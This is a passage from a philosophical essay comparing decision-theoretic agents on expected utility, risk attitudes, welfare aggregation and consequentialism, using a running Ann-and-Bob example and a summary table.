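The donation raises expected welfare from 3.5 to about 3.71, so a utilitarian who maximises expected utility should make it. With r(p) = p², the donation lowers the value of the future from −15.85 to −15.94, because the worst outcome counts for more. A cautious utilitarian would do better to support a painless end to humanity. If that reduced the chance of each long future by 0.002, it would raise the value to about −15.55. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew expects many people to treat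 this result as a reason to reject the argument's consequentialism or its theory of value. He takes no position on whether they should. Either way, two people who agree completely about what makes a future good can reach opposite conclusions about the donation if their attitudes to risk differ.

It also matters whether an agent adds up welfare before or after she takes risk into account. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, start with a way of ranking prospects for a single person. They prove that, for a fixed population, any such ranking determines exactly one ranking of prospects for the group that meets three conditions related to Pareto and impartiality. In effect, the group's ranking treats each option as an equal chance of being any of its members. If we rank the individual prospects by Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², the four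 options for Ann and Bob have these values:

- Equal shares: 5
- One winner: 0.5² × 10 = 2.5
- Both or neither: 0.5² × 11 = 2.75
- Ann only: 0.5² × 12 = 3

"Equal shares" is now best, although "Ann only" has a larger total. So this agent doesn't add up welfare, even though her ranking comes from a generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem. McCarthy and colleagues call expected utility "inessential to Harsanyi-style utilitarianism", but they recommend reserving "utilitarian" for rankings that also satisfy independence. This seems sensible, since those are the rankings that expected total welfare can represent, if we let welfare be more complicated than a single number.

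They also point out that if Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi is right, classic utilitarians may never have been committed to expected utility, since someone can add up welfare without having decided how to deal with risk.

### Maximising expected utility without adding welfare

The egalitarian maximises expected utility, and her values are as neutral as the utilitarian's, but she doesn't add up what different people have. For example, if Bob has nothing, she doesn't care whether Ann has 12 or 1.

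*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2010) defends a class of rules that includes the egalitarian's. For each outcome, we find the level of welfare that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then take the expected value of that level. For the egalitarian, this level is the welfare of the worse-off person, so Ann having 12 and Bob having nothing is as good as both having nothing. An earlier version, *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey 2006), characterises her particular rule, which economists call ex post maximin.

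Rules in this class follow people's own prospects when a risk creates no inequality. In "both or neither", Ann and Bob always end up equal, and the egalitarian's score of 11 is twice their expected welfare of 5.5. But when the egalitarian already knows how unequal the results will be, she judges the option by its results. In "one winner", one person is certain to get 10 and the other nothing, so the coin makes no difference to her.

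The egalitarian may therefore override preferences that everyone affected shares, as Penelope does when she splits the medicine. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) describe anyone who wants to be more egalitarian than Harsanyi's theorem allows as facing a choice between "irrationality and paternalism", meaning between giving up expected utility for social choices and giving up the Pareto principle. The egalitarian gives up the Pareto principle. Expected utility leads to a sum over persons only for someone who keeps that principle.

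### Representing values without a single utility function

The arbitrator is indifferent between "equal shares" and "one winner", and she prefers "both or neither" to each of them. But she can't rank "ann only" against "equal shares", because Ann would gain 7 and Bob would lose 5. She can't rank it against the other two options either.

Two numbers, Ann's expected welfare and Bob's, still represent her preferences exactly. She calculates each by adding across possible outcomes, but she isn't an expected-utility maximiser because she has no single number to maximise.

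*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* gives the example of a woman who wants fame, love and money. We can describe her preferences with two sums, 2 × fame + love and fame + 2 × love. She prefers an option if it is higher on one sum and no lower on the other, and considers money only if both sums are tied. One unit of fame is better than one unit of love on the first sum and worse on the second, so she can't compare them. But she prefers two units of fame to one unit of love, since the first sum favours fame by 4 to 1 and the second is tied. Her preferences are incomplete and give fame and love absolute priority over money, but three numbers for each option, the two sums and the amount of money, are enough to describe them fully. This works because her preferences satisfy independence, and the paper explains that any preferences that do so have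 a representation of this general kind.

Representing someone's values mathematically doesn't determine how she chooses when her preferences have gaps. Suppose the arbitrator can give 12 to Ann and nothing to Bob, 12 to Bob and nothing to Ann, or 1 to each. Robert Aumann suggested allowing any option unless the agent prefers a particular alternative to it. On this rule, she may give them 1 each, because each alternative would leave one of them worse off. Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which requires an option to be best according to at least one of the agent's utility functions. If Ann's welfare and Bob's are the only two functions, this rule forbids giving them 1 each. Both rules are compatible with the same preferences, so we can accept that an ideal agent's values have a mathematical representation without accepting any particular decision theory.

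The representation doesn't have to use numbers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which separates a similar cluster of claims about preferences in research on artificial agents, mentions conditional preference networks as one way to model incomplete preferences. Such a network might record that a diner prefers white wine if she is having fish and red wine if she is having beef, all else equal. It needn't specify how she compares white wine at a good table with red wine at a bad one.

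### Three more agents

An agent with lexical priorities might first minimise the expected number of people who end up with nothing, and consider total welfare only to break ties. She ranks "equal shares" first, followed by "ann only", "both or neither" and "one winner". She adds pairs of numbers across people and outcomes, but no real-valued utility function has expected values that match her preferences.

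Ann's mother has agent-relative utilities and counts Ann's welfare three times as much as Bob's. If Bob's mother does the reverse, Ann's mother gives "ann only" a utility of 36 and ranks it first, while Bob's mother gives it 12 and ranks it last. Both mothers still maximise expected utility.

A functional decision theorist who cares about total welfare scores the four options the same way the utilitarian does, because nobody has predicted her choice. She would disagree with a causal or evidential theorist only in certain cases, such as when someone has predicted what she will do.

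### The agents and the claims

In this table, "depends" means that the answer changes with the reading of the claim or with something that the four options leave open.

| | Causal or evidential theory | Expected utility | Consequentialist | Adds across | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Depends | Yes | Yes | Outcomes and persons | One function |
| Cautious utilitarian | No | No | Depends | Persons | One function |
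| Egalitarian | Depends | Yes | Yes | Outcomes | One function |
| Arbitrator | No | No | Depends | Outcomes | Two functions |
| Lexical agent | No | No | Yes | Outcomes and persons | Pairs of numbers |
| Ann's mother | Depends | Yes | Depends | Outcomes and persons, with unequal weights | One function |
| Functional theorist | No | Yes | Yes | Outcomes and persons | One function |

We can't tell from the four options whether the utilitarian, the egalitarian or Ann's mother is a causal or an evidential theorist. None of their choices affects the coin or is evidence about how it will land, so both theories use the same probabilities. If we also count von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as a standard decision theory, every expected-utility maximiser in the table follows one, including the functional theorist.

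The answers about consequentialism vary for different reasons. The cautious utilitarian ranks outcomes neutrally, but can satisfy Hammond's condition on decision trees only if she resolutely keeps to her plans. The arbitrator is neutral between Ann and Bob, but lacks the complete ranking of outcomes that Brown's definition requires.

Ann's mother counts as a consequentialist only if consequentialism doesn't require neutral value, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Those who require neutrality point out that many critics of consequentialism are actually attacking neutrality. Those who don't require it want to recognise what neutral theories have in common with egoism, which also judges acts only by their consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this broader definition includes even the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in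 Texas.
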